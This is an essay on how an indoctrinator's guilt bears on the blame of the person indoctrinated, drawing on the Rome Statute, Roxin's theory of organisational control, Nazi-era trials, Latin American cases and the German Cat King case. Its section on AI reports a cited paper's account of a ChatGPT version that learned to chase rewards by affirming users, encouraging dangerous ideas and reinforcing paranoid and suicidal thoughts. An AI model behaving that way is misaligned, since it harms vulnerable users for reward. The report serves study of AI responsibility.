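# When someone is indoctrinated into wrongdoing: the liability of the indoctrinator and the blame of the indoctrinated

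## The question and the legal terms it needs

Indoctrination here means instilling in someone the beliefs, loyalties or goals that later lead them to do wrong. The indoctrinator is the person or organisation that does this. Courts have dealt with indoctrinators mostly in trials of political and military leaders whose subordinates did the killing, and philosophers have discussed them using invented cases of manipulation. The question of who is to blame now also arises for companies that train AI models. People usually agree easily that the indoctrinator is to blame, but find it much harder to agree on how that affects the blame of the person indoctrinated.

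Suppose the leader of a camp takes in a twenty-year-old recruit. For six years, the leader controls what the recruit reads and whom he meets, and teaches him that the people of the next valley are vermin who only look human. The leader then tells him to kill a shopkeeper from that valley, and the recruit does it. The recruit is sane, nobody threatened him, and he knew the police would call it murder. A court convicts the leader. Is the recruit now less to blame than he was before the verdict, and if so, by how much?

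People use the word "blame" for two things that lawyers keep apart, culpability and liability. Culpability means being blameworthy for an act, which requires more than causing harm. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van has caused an injury but is not culpable for it. Liability means being answerable in law, through punishment or compensation, and it can exist with or without culpability. An employer often has to pay for damage done by a well-chosen and well-supervised employee. Compensation is also limited to the loss, so whatever the trainer pays the shopkeeper's family reduces what the follower owes them. This limit does not settle whether culpability also comes in a fixed quantity, which philosophers dispute.

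### Who counts as having committed the crime

Criminal lawyers sort the people involved in a crime by mode of liability, the legal description of how each of them took part. The basic division is between the principal, who counts in law as committing the crime, and the accessory, who contributes to someone else's crime. *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, defines a principal as someone who performs or causes the prohibited act with the required state of mind, and an accessory as someone who assists or encourages it. English courts can punish an accessory as if he were a principal. German courts do the same with a person who intentionally induces another to commit a crime, under the sections of the German Criminal Code quoted in English in *Individual criminal responsibility*. So the label determines whose crime the killing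 was, but it may make little difference to how many years the trainer serves.

The follower fired the gun, so he is the direct perpetrator, the person who physically carries out the crime. In common-law countries he would normally also be the only principal. Capps, in a University of Chicago dissertation, takes the usual explanation from a 1985 article by the legal scholar Sanford Kadish: a person has not committed a killing if the causal chain from their act to the death runs through someone else's voluntary act. Because the follower chose to shoot, the trainer is an accomplice to the murder, even though he talked to the follower for six years and the whole idea was his.

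An innocent agent is someone whom another person uses to carry out a crime and who is not culpable for it, such as a small child or a deceived person. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* illustrates the rule with an English case from 1840. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a vial of poison, called it medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse did not, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The law treats the boy's act as the mother's own, so she is guilty of murder. An American treatise, in the chapter *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability*, applies the same rule to someone who uses an insane person or coerces a sane one. It compares the person used to a marionette and states that accountability for the crime "shifts" to the person who controlled them.

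That wording is natural but somewhat misleading. The boy was innocent because he was five and didn't know what was in the vial. If the mother had left it out by accident, he would have been just as innocent, even though there would have been no murderer for his guilt to shift to.

Indirect perpetration means using another person to carry out a crime and being liable for it as a principal. There is little controversy when the person used is a child or has been deceived. The contested case is the one in which that person is guilty too. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, covers this case in article 25(3)(a), which makes a person responsible for a crime that he commits "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Ordering and inducing a crime come under subparagraph (b), and aiding and abetting under (c).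 A prosecutor who charges the trainer under (a) therefore alleges that he committed the killing through the person he trained, rather than that he ordered, induced or assisted it.

Judges of the International Criminal Court (2008) interpreted those words when they confirmed the charges against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. They recognised three kinds of principal: the person who physically carries out the crime, the person who shares control over it because the others depend on his part, and the person who controls the will of those who carry it out. They wrote that someone used as an instrument is typically not fully responsible, because he was mistaken, acted under duress or lacked the capacity for blame, but that sometimes both people are guilty as principals. In such cases, German scholars call the person in the background the "perpetrator behind the perpetrator". The idea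 goes back to the early work of Claus Roxin, who applied it above all to leaders of organisations.

In one of the judges' examples, someone misleads the direct perpetrator about the victim's identity. Suppose a gunman lies in wait for his rival, and a third man, knowing this, sends an enemy of his own down the path. The gunman shoots the enemy, mistaking him for the rival. The gunman is a murderer because he meant to kill the person in front of him. Under this doctrine, the third man, who chose the victim, has also committed murder through the gunman.

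Critics find this incoherent, and the judges recorded the complaint in a footnote. It is hard to see how the follower can be fully responsible and also be a tool whose will the leader controls. The judges replied that the drafters had deliberately written the possibility into the treaty. That is enough to establish what the court may do, but it doesn't resolve the critics' puzzle about control and responsibility.

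### Three answers about the follower

Exclusion is the view that once the trainer is convicted, his blame cancels the follower's. It treats the follower, a grown man, as a marionette. It implies that he goes free, or at least that nobody has grounds to blame him, however clearly he understood what he was doing.

Division is the view that the blame for the killing has a fixed total and that the trainer takes a share of it. If the total is 100 and the trainer's share is 70, the follower's share is 30. If a second trainer is then discovered with a share of 20, and the first trainer's share stays at 70, the follower's share falls to 10, although nothing about the follower or his act has changed.

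On the remaining view, coexistence, the trainer's blame does not change the follower's. Each is responsible for what he did himself, and there is no fixed total of blame to divide between them. A verdict against the trainer is therefore not evidence of how much blame the follower deserves.

Changing only the trainer's culpability shows how far apart these views are. If doctors discovered after the trial that the trainer had been insane throughout and was never culpable for anything, the recruit's six years in the camp and the beliefs he left with would be the same. Coexistence would leave his blame unchanged. Exclusion would raise it from nothing to whatever his own act deserves, and division would raise it from 30 to 100, because nobody else could share it. The last two results look strange, though division may still feel right to someone who sees the two men tried together.

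The wording of article 25(3)(a) rules out only one of the three views as a legal rule, the view that convicting the trainer clears the follower. Since the court can convict the trainer as a principal whether or not the follower is responsible, the trainer's conviction by itself neither clears nor convicts the follower. The article does not settle how much blame a guilty follower bears, so a judge could accept it and believe in either division or coexistence.

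### Impaired judgment and another person's guilt

People who want to blame the follower less may think that the years in the camp impaired his judgment or freedom, so that he could no longer weigh reasons as other people do. That is mitigation, or a full excuse if the impairment was bad enough. Or they may think that he deserves less blame because someone else is guilty, and only this second reason is displacement.

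The Rome Statute's grounds for excusing a person all concern that person's own situation, and duress is the clearest example. Under article 31, a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm can excuse someone who acts necessarily and reasonably to avoid it, without intending a greater harm. The threat may come from other people or from circumstances beyond his control, so a sailor can raise the same defence whether he faces a gun or a storm. The excuse therefore does not work by passing guilt to the source of the threat, since a storm cannot be guilty of anything.

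Not much in the treaty would help the recruit. Article 31 also covers mental disease, but only where it destroys the capacity to understand or control one's conduct, and six years of teaching probably distorted his judgment without destroying that capacity. Under article 32, a mistake of fact excuses only if it negates the mental element of the crime. He was badly wrong about what the shopkeeper's life was worth, but he knew he was shooting a man and meant to. Under article 33, superior orders excuse someone only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. If he had been seventeen at the time of the shooting, the court could not have tried him, but article 26 limits only the court's jurisdiction and implies nothing about how much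 a seventeen-year-old is to blame.

That would leave him asking for a lower sentence, and the two reasons are hardest to tell apart in sentencing because the same evidence supports both. Testimony about the camp shows how wicked the trainer was and also what he did to the recruit's mind. A judge who hears it and gives the recruit twenty years instead of thirty could be doing so for either reason. One way to tell is to ask whether the judge would still take off ten years if no one had indoctrinated the recruit and he had reached the same beliefs, with the same damage to his judgment, through illness and years spent alone. If so, the reason was mitigation, and if not, it was displacement.

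Coexistence is compatible with greatly reduced blame for the follower. If the training had severely damaged his mind, he might bear no blame at all, yet none would have passed from him to the trainer. A light sentence, or even an acquittal, is therefore weak evidence for exclusion or division unless we know the reasons for it. This distinction between reducing blame and transferring it matters in every case that follows, from the trials of leaders to the AI incidents.

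### Why the question arises for AI

Developers instil a model's goals through training, in which they adjust its numerical parameters over many rounds until its outputs score well on measures they have chosen. If the model later does harm, the developer is in roughly the same position as the indoctrinator. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the model counts as someone who could be in the position of the indoctrinated person.

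*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two camps. The first holds that an AI system could in principle have the capacities that moral agency requires, including rationality and normative judgment, if its organisation were complex enough. The second holds that current systems fall short because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentions or the ability to act for reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes the second view. It argues that people can judge a language model's outputs as good or bad, but that responsibility stays with the designers, deployers, users and institutions. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) also places culpability on the humans, and grades it by what each party knew or should have known, from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. Randomness in a model's outputs does not excuse the developer, who is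 culpable for deciding to build a system with that range of outputs rather than for the particular output.

Altehenger and her co-authors argue for the opposite conclusion, which they admit is surprising. They say that some AI systems can be blameworthy in one ordinary sense, because their behaviour can show "quality of will", roughly what an agent cares about and how much.

If the sceptics are right, a model is at most an innocent agent, like the boy with the vial, so it has no blame that the developer's guilt could cancel, reduce or leave unchanged. If Altehenger and her co-authors are right, all three effects are possible for at least some systems. The comparison with the camp is also loose because the trainer there got the follower he wanted, while a developer may not. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes AI systems that pursued goals nobody had explicitly trained or requested. One version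 of ChatGPT learned that positive responses to users earned it rewards, then encouraged some users' dangerous ideas and reinforced their paranoid and suicidal thoughts. The paper concludes that governance cannot rest only on holding an AI agent's "principals" accountable, by which it means the people on whose behalf the agent acts, not principals in the criminal law sense.

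## Adolf Eichmann and Roxin's theory of control over an organisation

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, West German courts trying men who had shot or deported people for the Nazi state often concluded that these men had only assisted in other people's murders. In 1963 Claus Roxin, a criminal lawyer in Hamburg, proposed a theory that would treat the superiors as principals and still hold the men who did the killing fully responsible. Courts in several countries have since used it to convict leaders. The theory is relevant here because Roxin wanted to blame the leader fully without reducing the follower's blame. He was not writing about indoctrination, however, and his theory applies equally to subordinates who have not been indoctrinated.

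### How killers became accessories

The courts relied on what German lawyers call the subjective theory, which distinguishes principals from accessories by their attitude to the crime, regardless of who carries it out. An accessory subordinates his will to another person's and lets that person decide whether the crime will happen, while a principal recognises no will above his own. According to Czisnik (2021), in *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963*, the theory was developed in the nineteenth century by the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court until 1945.

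In 1940 the court applied this even to a woman who had drowned her unmarried sister's newborn baby in a bathtub, with the mother's agreement. She had done everything the crime required with her own hands, but the court held that she was only an accessory. The judges reasoned that whether someone wants a crime as his own depends mainly on how much interest he has in the result, and here the mother had the interest.

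Judges who reasoned this way could treat almost anyone who killed for a dictatorship as an accessory, because the policy was never his own. Adalbert Rückerl, who ran the central office for investigating Nazi crimes for many years, noted that nearly all the judgments named Hitler, Himmler, Heydrich and others at the top as chiefly responsible. At Ulm in 1958, prosecutors charged members of a mobile killing unit as co-perpetrators of massacres in the German-Lithuanian border region, but the court convicted them as accessories.

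Officials behind desks could benefit too. Georg Leibbrandt had headed a department in the ministry for the occupied eastern territories, and one of his subordinates had given the ministry's consent to killings of Jews there. The German lawyers who reviewed his file after the war thought he met the conditions for indirect perpetration, yet they recommended treating him as an accessory because he had acted under orders. (The courts then refused to try him at all, for lack of proof that he had known what was happening.)

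The best-known judgment of this kind concerned Bogdan Stashinsky, an agent trained to kill by the KGB, the Soviet security service. In 1957 and 1959 he killed two exiled Ukrainian politicians in Munich with a pistol that sprayed poison. He knew what the pistol did and fired it himself both times, but in 1962 the West German Federal Court of Justice convicted him only as an accessory, because it considered the men in Moscow who had sent him the real murderers. It sentenced him to eight years, whereas a murderer would have received life.

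This comes close to displacement. If Stashinsky had thought of the killings himself and carried them out in the same way, the court would have called him a murderer. Under the subjective theory, his guilt was lower because he had adopted the will of people above him, regardless of his capacity to judge what he was doing. In 1963 the criminal lawyer Jürgen Baumann complained that the courts were attributing the Nazi crimes to one perpetrator and sixty million accessories.

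### The judgment in Jerusalem

Adolf Eichmann was the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews from across Europe to the ghettos and extermination camps. Israeli agents captured him in Argentina in 1960, and the District Court of Jerusalem convicted him in December 1961. He had worked mostly from an office in Berlin, so anyone who measured guilt by nearness to the killing would have ranked him well below the camp guards.

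The judges refused to measure responsibility by closeness to the actual killer. In a crime involving so many people at so many levels, they wrote, responsibility generally increases as one moves away from the man who holds the weapon towards the higher levels of command.

Distance alone can hardly be the reason, because a typist in Eichmann's office was as far from the gas chambers as he was but could not send anyone there. Herbert Jäger, a criminologist who had encouraged Roxin to work on the subject, later added that people who organise mass murder from afar never see what might have made them stop, so their inhibitions weaken as their influence grows (quoted in Czisnik). This explains how an office worker could do so much harm so calmly, but does not excuse him.

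The Jerusalem judges ranked people by responsibility, and their ranking is consistent with either division or coexistence. If blame is a fixed total, the ranking gives the largest share to those at the top. But the judges did not write that Eichmann's greater guilt reduced the shooter's, and they were not trying a shooter, so they did not need to measure one's guilt.

### A third route to indirect perpetration

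Roxin took the subject of his 1963 paper from a book on principals and accessories that was already in press. A leading law journal, the *Juristenzeitung*, refused to print the paper. It was the only time this happened to him, and he later took it as a sign of how politically sensitive the subject still was.

Roxin began by criticising the Stashinsky judgment. The criminal code defined the roles by what people do: co-perpetrators carry out a crime jointly, instigators bring someone to commit it, and aiders knowingly help. The court had replaced these definitions with a test of attitude, which made its decisions hard to predict. Interest in the result was also a poor test, because instigators and aiders usually want the crime to happen too. Roxin instead proposed a test of control, under which the indirect perpetrator is the person who controls the course of events.

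Until then, German lawyers had recognised two ways of controlling a crime that someone else carries out, deception and coercion. The mother who told the nurse that the poison was medicine used deception. A robber who threatens to shoot a bank clerk's child unless the clerk opens the safe uses coercion. In both cases the person in the background has control because something is wrong with the other person's choice, since the nurse did not know what was in the vial and the clerk had no acceptable alternative.

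Küpper explains in *Der Täter hinter dem Täter* that indirect perpetration was originally a way of filling gaps in the law. If the person who carried out the act had no intent, there was no intentional crime to instigate, and the person behind him might have escaped liability. No such gap exists when the direct perpetrator is guilty, which is partly why lawyers found it odd to look for a second perpetrator behind him.

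Neither deception nor coercion fits Eichmann's case. The men who ran the gas chambers knew that they were killing people. They were under orders, but an order is not a threat to someone's life, and a court could not assume that every one of them would have been shot for refusing. Roxin pointed out that if only the men who did the killing were perpetrators, then Eichmann would not be one, and neither would the head of the secret service that sent Stashinsky, or Hitler, who had set the extermination in motion. Roxin could not accept this, so he proposed control over an organisation as a third basis for treating someone as the perpetrator of a crime that others carry out.

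Under Roxin's theory, the person in the background must have authority to give orders within the organisation. It does not matter whether the crime was his idea or he passed on an order from above, so long as he can direct the people beneath him without leaving them to decide whether to commit it. Eichmann both took and gave orders, and Roxin concluded that he was an indirect perpetrator for the same reason as his superiors. Many people in a chain of command can therefore be indirect perpetrators of the same killing.

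The organisation must also have detached itself from the law, either generally or in the area where the crimes take place. An ordinary police chief who orders a murder cannot count on obedience, because his officers can refuse and expect the courts to back them. If the state has abandoned the law, an officer who objects has nobody to turn to. Roxin thought that gangs and underground movements could also meet this condition, though he never said exactly when an organisation becomes detached. He rejected the German courts' later extension of the theory to ordinary companies (Rotsch, 2007, *Der ökonomische Täterbegriff*).

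### One guard in a hundred

Authority and lawlessness alone do not give the leader control over a particular killing. Roxin relied on replaceability to establish that control, meaning that when one subordinate refuses, another in the organisation takes over.

Suppose a commandant orders the shooting of a prisoner in a camp with a hundred guards, one of whom would refuse. If the order reaches that man, a sergeant hands the rifle to someone else, and the prisoner dies a few minutes later. The commandant does not need to know which guard would refuse or to change that guard's mind.

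A rough calculation shows how little the person giving the order depends on any one guard. If each guard independently has a one in a hundred chance of refusing, the order fails once in a hundred times with no replacement, once in ten thousand with one replacement, and once in a million with two. Even if each guard were as likely to refuse as to obey, ten in a row would refuse only about once in a thousand times.

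The commandant's control does not require the guards to have weak or damaged wills. Each guard can refuse, and one did. The commandant still controls whether the prisoner dies because he can replace a guard who refuses. His control has limits, since one refusal may encourage others, and the guards' decisions would no longer be independent. If enough guards refuse together, the killing stops and the commandant loses the control that made him a principal.

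The leader of a camp who spends six years on a single recruit is in nearly the opposite position. He may have shaped the recruit's mind thoroughly, but if the recruit refuses, he has nobody else to send. Roxin's theory in its 1963 form would therefore not make him a principal. It could if he had two hundred recruits and any of them would do. Even then, the theory would not require the six years of teaching, because a court could apply it equally to an army of conscripts who believed none of the propaganda.

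The guard cannot use his replaceability as a defence. Eichmann's lawyer argued in Jerusalem that the crimes would have happened anyway. Roxin replied that a person who commits a crime does not escape responsibility, or become a mere accessory, just because someone else would otherwise have committed it. This has to be right, because any of the hundred guards could make the same argument, and if it worked for one it would work for all of them, leaving none of them answerable for the prisoner's death. Replaceability makes the leader a principal because it shows how much power he had, but it has no bearing on what the guard knew, wanted or was able to do.

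Roxin designed his theory to allow this kind of coexistence. The leader is liable because he commanded the organisation, and the guard because he decided to shoot. The theory has no fixed total of liability to divide, so adding another superior to the chain does not reduce the guard's liability. On the division view, each superior from Eichmann up to Hitler would take a share, and the guard might be left with almost none. Roxin's theory deals only with legal roles, however, so it does not settle how long the guard's sentence should be or whether moral blame works the same way as legal liability.

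### The readiness to act

In 2006 Roxin changed the theory. He wrote that replaceability is more developed in some criminal organisations than in others, so it was better not to base the leader's control on it alone. He added another basis, the direct perpetrator's readiness to act. Someone who carries out the final act in a lawless organisation is subject to many influences specific to that organisation. These do not remove his responsibility, but they make him readier to commit the crime than other potential offenders, which makes the leader's order more likely to succeed.

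Rotsch called Roxin's revision almost a scientific sensation. Schroeder had argued since 1965 that the leader's control rests on using someone who is unconditionally ready to act, and Roxin published the revision in a volume in Friedrich-Christian Schroeder's honour. Rotsch thinks Roxin instead adopted a narrower idea from his student Manfred Heinrich, who wrote of an inclination to offend typical of organisations. The difference matters because a person can be determined to kill for reasons unrelated to an organisation. Schroeder illustrated his view with a textbook case much like the ambush described earlier, in which the gunman is fully ready to act and there is no organisation.

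This change makes the follower's state of mind relevant to the theory for the first time, so indoctrination may now count. Propaganda, pressure from comrades and fear for one's career could plausibly make a guard readier to shoot. Evidence of these influences would now help to prove the leader's control, and the guard's lawyer could use the same evidence to argue that the guard was less able to resist.

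Both arguments may succeed without shifting blame between the two men, since a shorter sentence for the guard would be mitigation. Roxin said explicitly that the influences do not excuse the guard, but he left open how far they might mitigate. In some cases they might not mitigate at all, since a man who has become eager to kill does not obviously deserve sympathy.

### Free and yet a tool

Roxin's critics say that his position is inconsistent, because a guard who decides freely whether to shoot is not under the commandant's control. Some accept the principle of responsibility, the rule that nobody can be an indirect perpetrator through a person who is fully responsible.

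Roxin replied that the two descriptions come from different viewpoints. From his own position, the guard is a free person who chooses to kill and answers for that choice. From the leader's, he is one of many interchangeable people who could do the job. Ambos, in *Command responsibility and Organisationsherrschaft*, illustrates the leader's viewpoint with an interview in which Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator, said that the chief of the army always asks "what are you going to do?", and that how to do it is a question for the chief of intelligence.

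The reply can be put without talk of viewpoints, which can sound evasive because a contradiction does not go away when two people look at it from different places. The guard can control whether he shoots while the leader controls whether the prisoner dies, because these are different things. Similarly, a newspaper owner can make sure that tomorrow's paper appears even though every printer is free to stay at home. The word "tool" is misleading because the leader's tool is the organisation. The individual guard is a tool only in the weak sense that he is one of the people the organisation depends on.

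So the bare charge of contradiction fails. Ambos presses a more awkward point, which is that courts convict people of particular killings, and a leader who can count on the organisation in general may still not control the particular killing. If a guard or a whole patrol on the East German border had refused to fire at someone climbing the wall, there would have been nobody else on the spot. By the time a replacement arrived, the refugee would have been in the West. The general who gave the order could be sure that guards would stand at the wall the next day, but that would not have helped him with this refugee. (The leaders convicted in the German judgment of 1994 on the border shootings were in this general's position.)

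Stashinsky's case also fits the theory poorly, although his trial was Roxin's starting point. He was a trained specialist, alone in a foreign city. If he had refused, no second agent would have stepped in soon, but the KGB could probably have sent another man months later, and the victim might then have died anyway. Whether the KGB's chiefs controlled the killing therefore depends on whether a death months later, caused by another agent, counts as the same crime. Ambos thinks that control over the specific act requires an immediately available replacement, and that organisations rarely have one. He argues, for example, that if a torturer disobeys and nobody can take over at once, the leadership does not control that act of torture.

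Eichmann's position raises a further difficulty. His superiors controlled the crime through him only if they could replace him, which they could not simply have done if he was indispensable to the whole plan. Yet if he was replaceable, it is less clear that he controlled the people below him. Ambos considers this a double problem for anyone in the middle of a hierarchy, and he sees something similar with Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz. He accepts that Eichmann was a perpetrator but doubts that the theory has explained what kind. Roxin could answer that most managers can be replaced by their superiors and still have power over their subordinates. That answer is fairly good for a well-staffed bureaucracy, but weaker for someone with rare skills or personal authority.

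Ambos would remedy the weakness in replaceability by adding an argument from the legal scholar Uwe Murmann. Murmann argues that the state has a special duty to protect its citizens, so when its leaders order one citizen to harm another, they violate the victim's relationship with the state, while the person who obeys violates the relationship between citizens. Each commits a separate wrong, which fits well with holding both responsible. The argument is less convincing as an account of control, because someone can break a duty to protect a victim without controlling what happens to him. It also doesn't easily cover gangs and rebel groups, which owe their victims no such duty. Ambos accepts that a court must first establish who could direct whom, and that the argument from duty can only supplement those facts.

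These doubts weaken the case for calling some leaders principals, but they do not lessen the guard's responsibility. The guard still decided to shoot, even if no replacement was available and the leader had no control over the particular killing.

### Co-perpetration and instigation

German scholars who reject Roxin's solution would still convict the leader. Some, including Günther Jakobs, would convict him as a co-perpetrator, someone who commits the crime jointly with the person who carries it out. Others, such as Rolf Dietrich Herzberg, would convict him as an instigator, someone who induces another person to commit a crime.

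Co-perpetration avoids having to treat anyone as another person's tool, but it normally requires a shared decision and joint action. A minister and a camp guard may never have met or known each other's names, and the guard had no say in the plan. Their relationship is hierarchical, whereas co-perpetrators are something like partners. The Nuremberg tribunal faced a related problem when prosecutors asked it to declare Hitler's cabinet a criminal organisation. The judges found no proof that the cabinet had acted as a group after 1937, when it no longer met. Czisnik argues that the absence of meetings was a sign of a lawless system based on obedience to a remote leader, and that a legal model based on collaboration could not capture this.

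Instigation fits the bare facts better, since the leader ordered a killing and a responsible person carried it out. Calling the leader an instigator also would not reduce his punishment under German law. Roxin objected that an ordinary instigator has to leave the decision to the person he has persuaded. If that person backs out, the instigator must start again with someone else or give up, whereas a commandant can simply order the next guard to do it. That difference in power is real, but it depends on whether the subordinate can be replaced, and the case for instigation is stronger where this is doubtful. Instigation may well be the better label for what Stashinsky's superiors did.

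Courts have not always distinguished between these forms of liability. In December 1998 the Spanish investigating judge Baltasar Garzón described Pinochet as an instigator, a co-perpetrator and someone who sometimes had absolute control over the execution of the crimes. He also wrote that the participants were hardly replaceable, which is nearly the opposite of Roxin's requirement that they be replaceable.

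The guard has committed murder and is fully responsible for it, whether the leader is classed as an indirect perpetrator, a co-perpetrator or an instigator. Of the solutions German lawyers discussed, only the subjective theory reduced the follower's guilt because of the leader's role, and neither Roxin nor his critics wanted that for men who had killed with their own hands.

### The theory in Argentina and Peru

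Latin American courts took up the theory long before the International Criminal Court did. In December 1985 the federal appeals court in Buenos Aires applied it to the commanders of the juntas that had ruled Argentina during the "dirty war". The commanders had adopted a plan of secret abductions, torture and killing, and left others to carry it out. The judges saw the whole apparatus as the instrument, and the people who worked in it as interchangeable. They were struck that the commanders could stop the disappearances when they chose, and did so once the operations no longer served their purposes.

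A majority of Argentina's Supreme Court then rejected the theory. It held that only someone who carries out the elements of a crime himself can be a principal, and it reclassified the commanders as "necessary participants" without changing their sentences. The judges disagreed about whose crime it was, but neither view cleared the men who had carried out the abductions.

Peru's courts also had to deal with ideology. Abimael Guzmán led Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement whose fighters killed more than eighty villagers at Lucanamarca. His lawyers argued that members of a guerrilla movement are not replaceable, because it lacks the state's large supply of trained people. In 2006 the National Criminal Chamber accepted that obedience could come instead from the members' commitment to the movement's goals. In 2007 the Supreme Court again required replaceability but set a lower standard.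 It was enough that another member could complete the crime later, and Guzmán had plenty of volunteers.

Of these courts, the chamber came closest to a theory of indoctrination, because it treated the followers' beliefs as part of what made their leader's orders effective. Its reasoning is also the part of the case law that fits Roxin's theory least well. A person who kills out of conviction acts on reasons he regards as his own, and a movement that depends on conviction can lose its killers if they change their minds. Still, shared belief can make people predictable, and a leader who can predict that nearly all his followers will obey does not need to control any of them individually.

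Peru's most famous use of the theory was in the case of Alberto Fujimori, president from 1990 to 2000. On 7 April 2009, a court convicted him over crimes committed by a secret army unit, the Colina group, and sentenced him to 25 years. The group had killed civilians at Barrios Altos in 1991 and abducted and killed people from La Cantuta university in 1992. Nobody alleged that Fujimori had shot anyone himself, but the judges held that he had controlled the crimes through the state's apparatus of power. Human Rights Watch's *Peru* (2009), published on the day of the verdict, called the conviction a victory for human rights.

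They applied conditions that included command power, replaceability and the heightened readiness of the person who carries out the crime, which Pariona Arana (2011) discusses in *El posicionamiento de la teoría de la autoría mediata por organización*, published in Peru's official judicial journal. They took the readiness condition from the Guzmán case and applied it to soldiers in a small, specialised unit, where replaceability is harder to assume. The soldiers' readiness to kill thus became part of the case against the president, but it did not excuse the soldiers.

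## The Cat King case: two people who made a third believe he had to kill

In July 1986 a West German police officer stabbed a florist in her shop because two people close to him had convinced him that a being called the Cat King would destroy millions of people unless he killed her. The pair commanded no organisation and had nobody else to send, so Roxin's theory could not make them principals. The Federal Court of Justice nevertheless held them to be principals in its judgment of 15 September 1988, because they had controlled the officer through a belief they had deliberately given him. It held that he was guilty too. According to Koch (2008), in *Grundfälle zur mittelbaren Täterschaft, § 25 I Alt. 2 StGB*, this was the first time the court accepted a perpetrator behind the perpetrator.

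### How R came to believe in the Cat King

German lawyers know the officer as R, and the woman and man who deceived him as H and P. *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)* (Kretschmer, 2020) reprints the facts from the judgment. R was suggestible and had a limited capacity for critical judgment, but he also tried to believe H because he loved her. H and P first persuaded him that pimps and gangsters were threatening H, which made him her protector. They then used acting tricks, pretended to have hypnotic and clairvoyant powers and staged mystical rituals, until he believed in a Cat King who had embodied evil for thousands of years and now threatened the world.

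He came to think he had a calling to fight the Cat King at their side. On their orders he went through tests of courage, had himself baptised a Catholic and swore eternal loyalty to H. At this stage H and P were using him for their own amusement.

In the middle of 1986, H learned that a former boyfriend had married. Out of hatred and jealousy, she decided to have R kill the man's wife. P tacitly agreed because he wanted to get rid of R, who was his rival according to *Katzenkönig-Fall (BGHSt. 35, 347)*, a case sheet for law students from Freie Universität Berlin. H told R that the Cat King demanded the woman as a human sacrifice because R had made so many mistakes. She said she would have to leave him, and the Cat King would destroy humanity or at least millions of people, if R did not kill the woman soon.

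R recognised that this would be murder. He looked for a way out and cited the commandment against killing, but H and P answered that it did not apply to them, since God had told them to save humanity. H made him swear by Jesus that he would kill a human being, and warned him that breaking the oath would curse his soul for ever. His conscience troubled him, but he weighed one woman's life against millions and decided to kill her.

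Late on 30 July he went to her flower shop and pretended he wanted to buy roses. He stabbed her from behind, in the neck, face and body, with a knife P had given him. When people came to help her, he ran away because his "mission" required him to escape unrecognised. He expected her to die. She survived with serious injuries, according to lecture slides from the Universität Zürich.

The trial court sentenced H and P to life imprisonment for attempted murder. It gave R nine years and ordered his placement in a psychiatric hospital. Readers could easily take this gap to mean that blame had moved from R to the people who deceived him, so the legal grounds for treating him more leniently matter.

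### Why R remained guilty

R could not claim that he was defending anyone, because he knew that the florist was not attacking anybody. He could not rely on necessity either, because section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies harming one interest to save a much weightier one only from a present danger, and there was none.

But he believed there was one, and German courts do not hold a person guilty of an intentional crime if the facts he wrongly believed in would have justified his act. So the Federal Court had to consider whether R could lawfully have killed the florist if the Cat King had been real. It held that he could not, because section 34 does not allow anyone to weigh one life against others. R was therefore mistaken about what the law permits as well as about the Cat King's existence.

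Under section 17, a mistake of law removes guilt if the person could not have avoided it. If he could have, he remains guilty, but the court may reduce his sentence. R had recognised that the killing would be murder. This is consistent with his not realising he was doing wrong only if he thought the prohibition was valid in general but suspended for him, which is what H and P had told him.

The court found the mistake avoidable, for reasons set out in Hefendehl's *Vorlesung Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil*. R was a police officer, and even allowing for his abilities and his delusions, he could have examined his conscience properly and asked someone he trusted, such as a clergyman. He would then have understood that the law does not let people weigh a number of lives against one.

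That is a demanding standard for someone in R's state. He raised the right objection, but to the two people who had an answer ready. Still, as a police officer and a newly baptised Catholic, he probably had colleagues and a priest he could have spoken to. The recruit in the camp was worse off in this respect, because for six years the leader controlled whom he met.

Hefendehl also explains why R had no excuse under section 35, which covers people who break the law to avert a danger to themselves or someone close to them. H had told R that R had already lived several times and that his soul would return, so R did not fear for his own life, and he was not thinking of his relatives. A more frightened man could at least have tried to use this excuse, but R could not, partly because H had deceived him so thoroughly.

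Kretschmer thinks the court should not have asked what the law would be if the Cat King were real. Suppose the Cat King had demanded that R destroy a picture. Anyone may damage property to save lives, so on the court's approach R's superstition would have cleared him completely. Kretschmer considers this plainly wrong. German law does not punish people who try to kill by black magic, and he argues that if superstition cannot make someone guilty, it should not help a defendant either. On his view, R made no mistake that the law should recognise, and only the condition of his mind reduced his guilt.

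The picture example is less absurd than Kretschmer suggests, because someone who believes that slashing a canvas will save millions of people does not seem very blameworthy. But his objection separates two reasons for leniency towards an indoctrinated person. The court could reduce R's sentence because of what he believed about right and wrong, whereas Kretschmer would reduce it only because R's mind was working badly. A mentally healthy person who had absorbed the same superstition could therefore get a lower sentence on the court's view, but not on Kretschmer's.

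R qualified on both counts. Psychological experts described his personality as "highly abnormal" and deeply disturbed, but not enough to remove his criminal responsibility. The Freie Universität Berlin sheet lists three grounds for reducing his sentence: the florist survived, his responsibility was diminished, and he was under an avoidable mistake of law. The guilt of H and P is not among them. If R had invented the Cat King himself during an illness and stabbed the same woman, a court could have reduced his sentence on the same three grounds, so the reduction mitigated his blame without shifting it to H and P.

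The judgment also departs from the same court's 1962 decision on Stashinsky. R had no interest of his own in the florist's death and was carrying out a plan made by people whose will he had adopted. Under the subjective theory, there were good grounds for treating him as an accessory, but the court treated him as a perpetrator.

### How H and P controlled him

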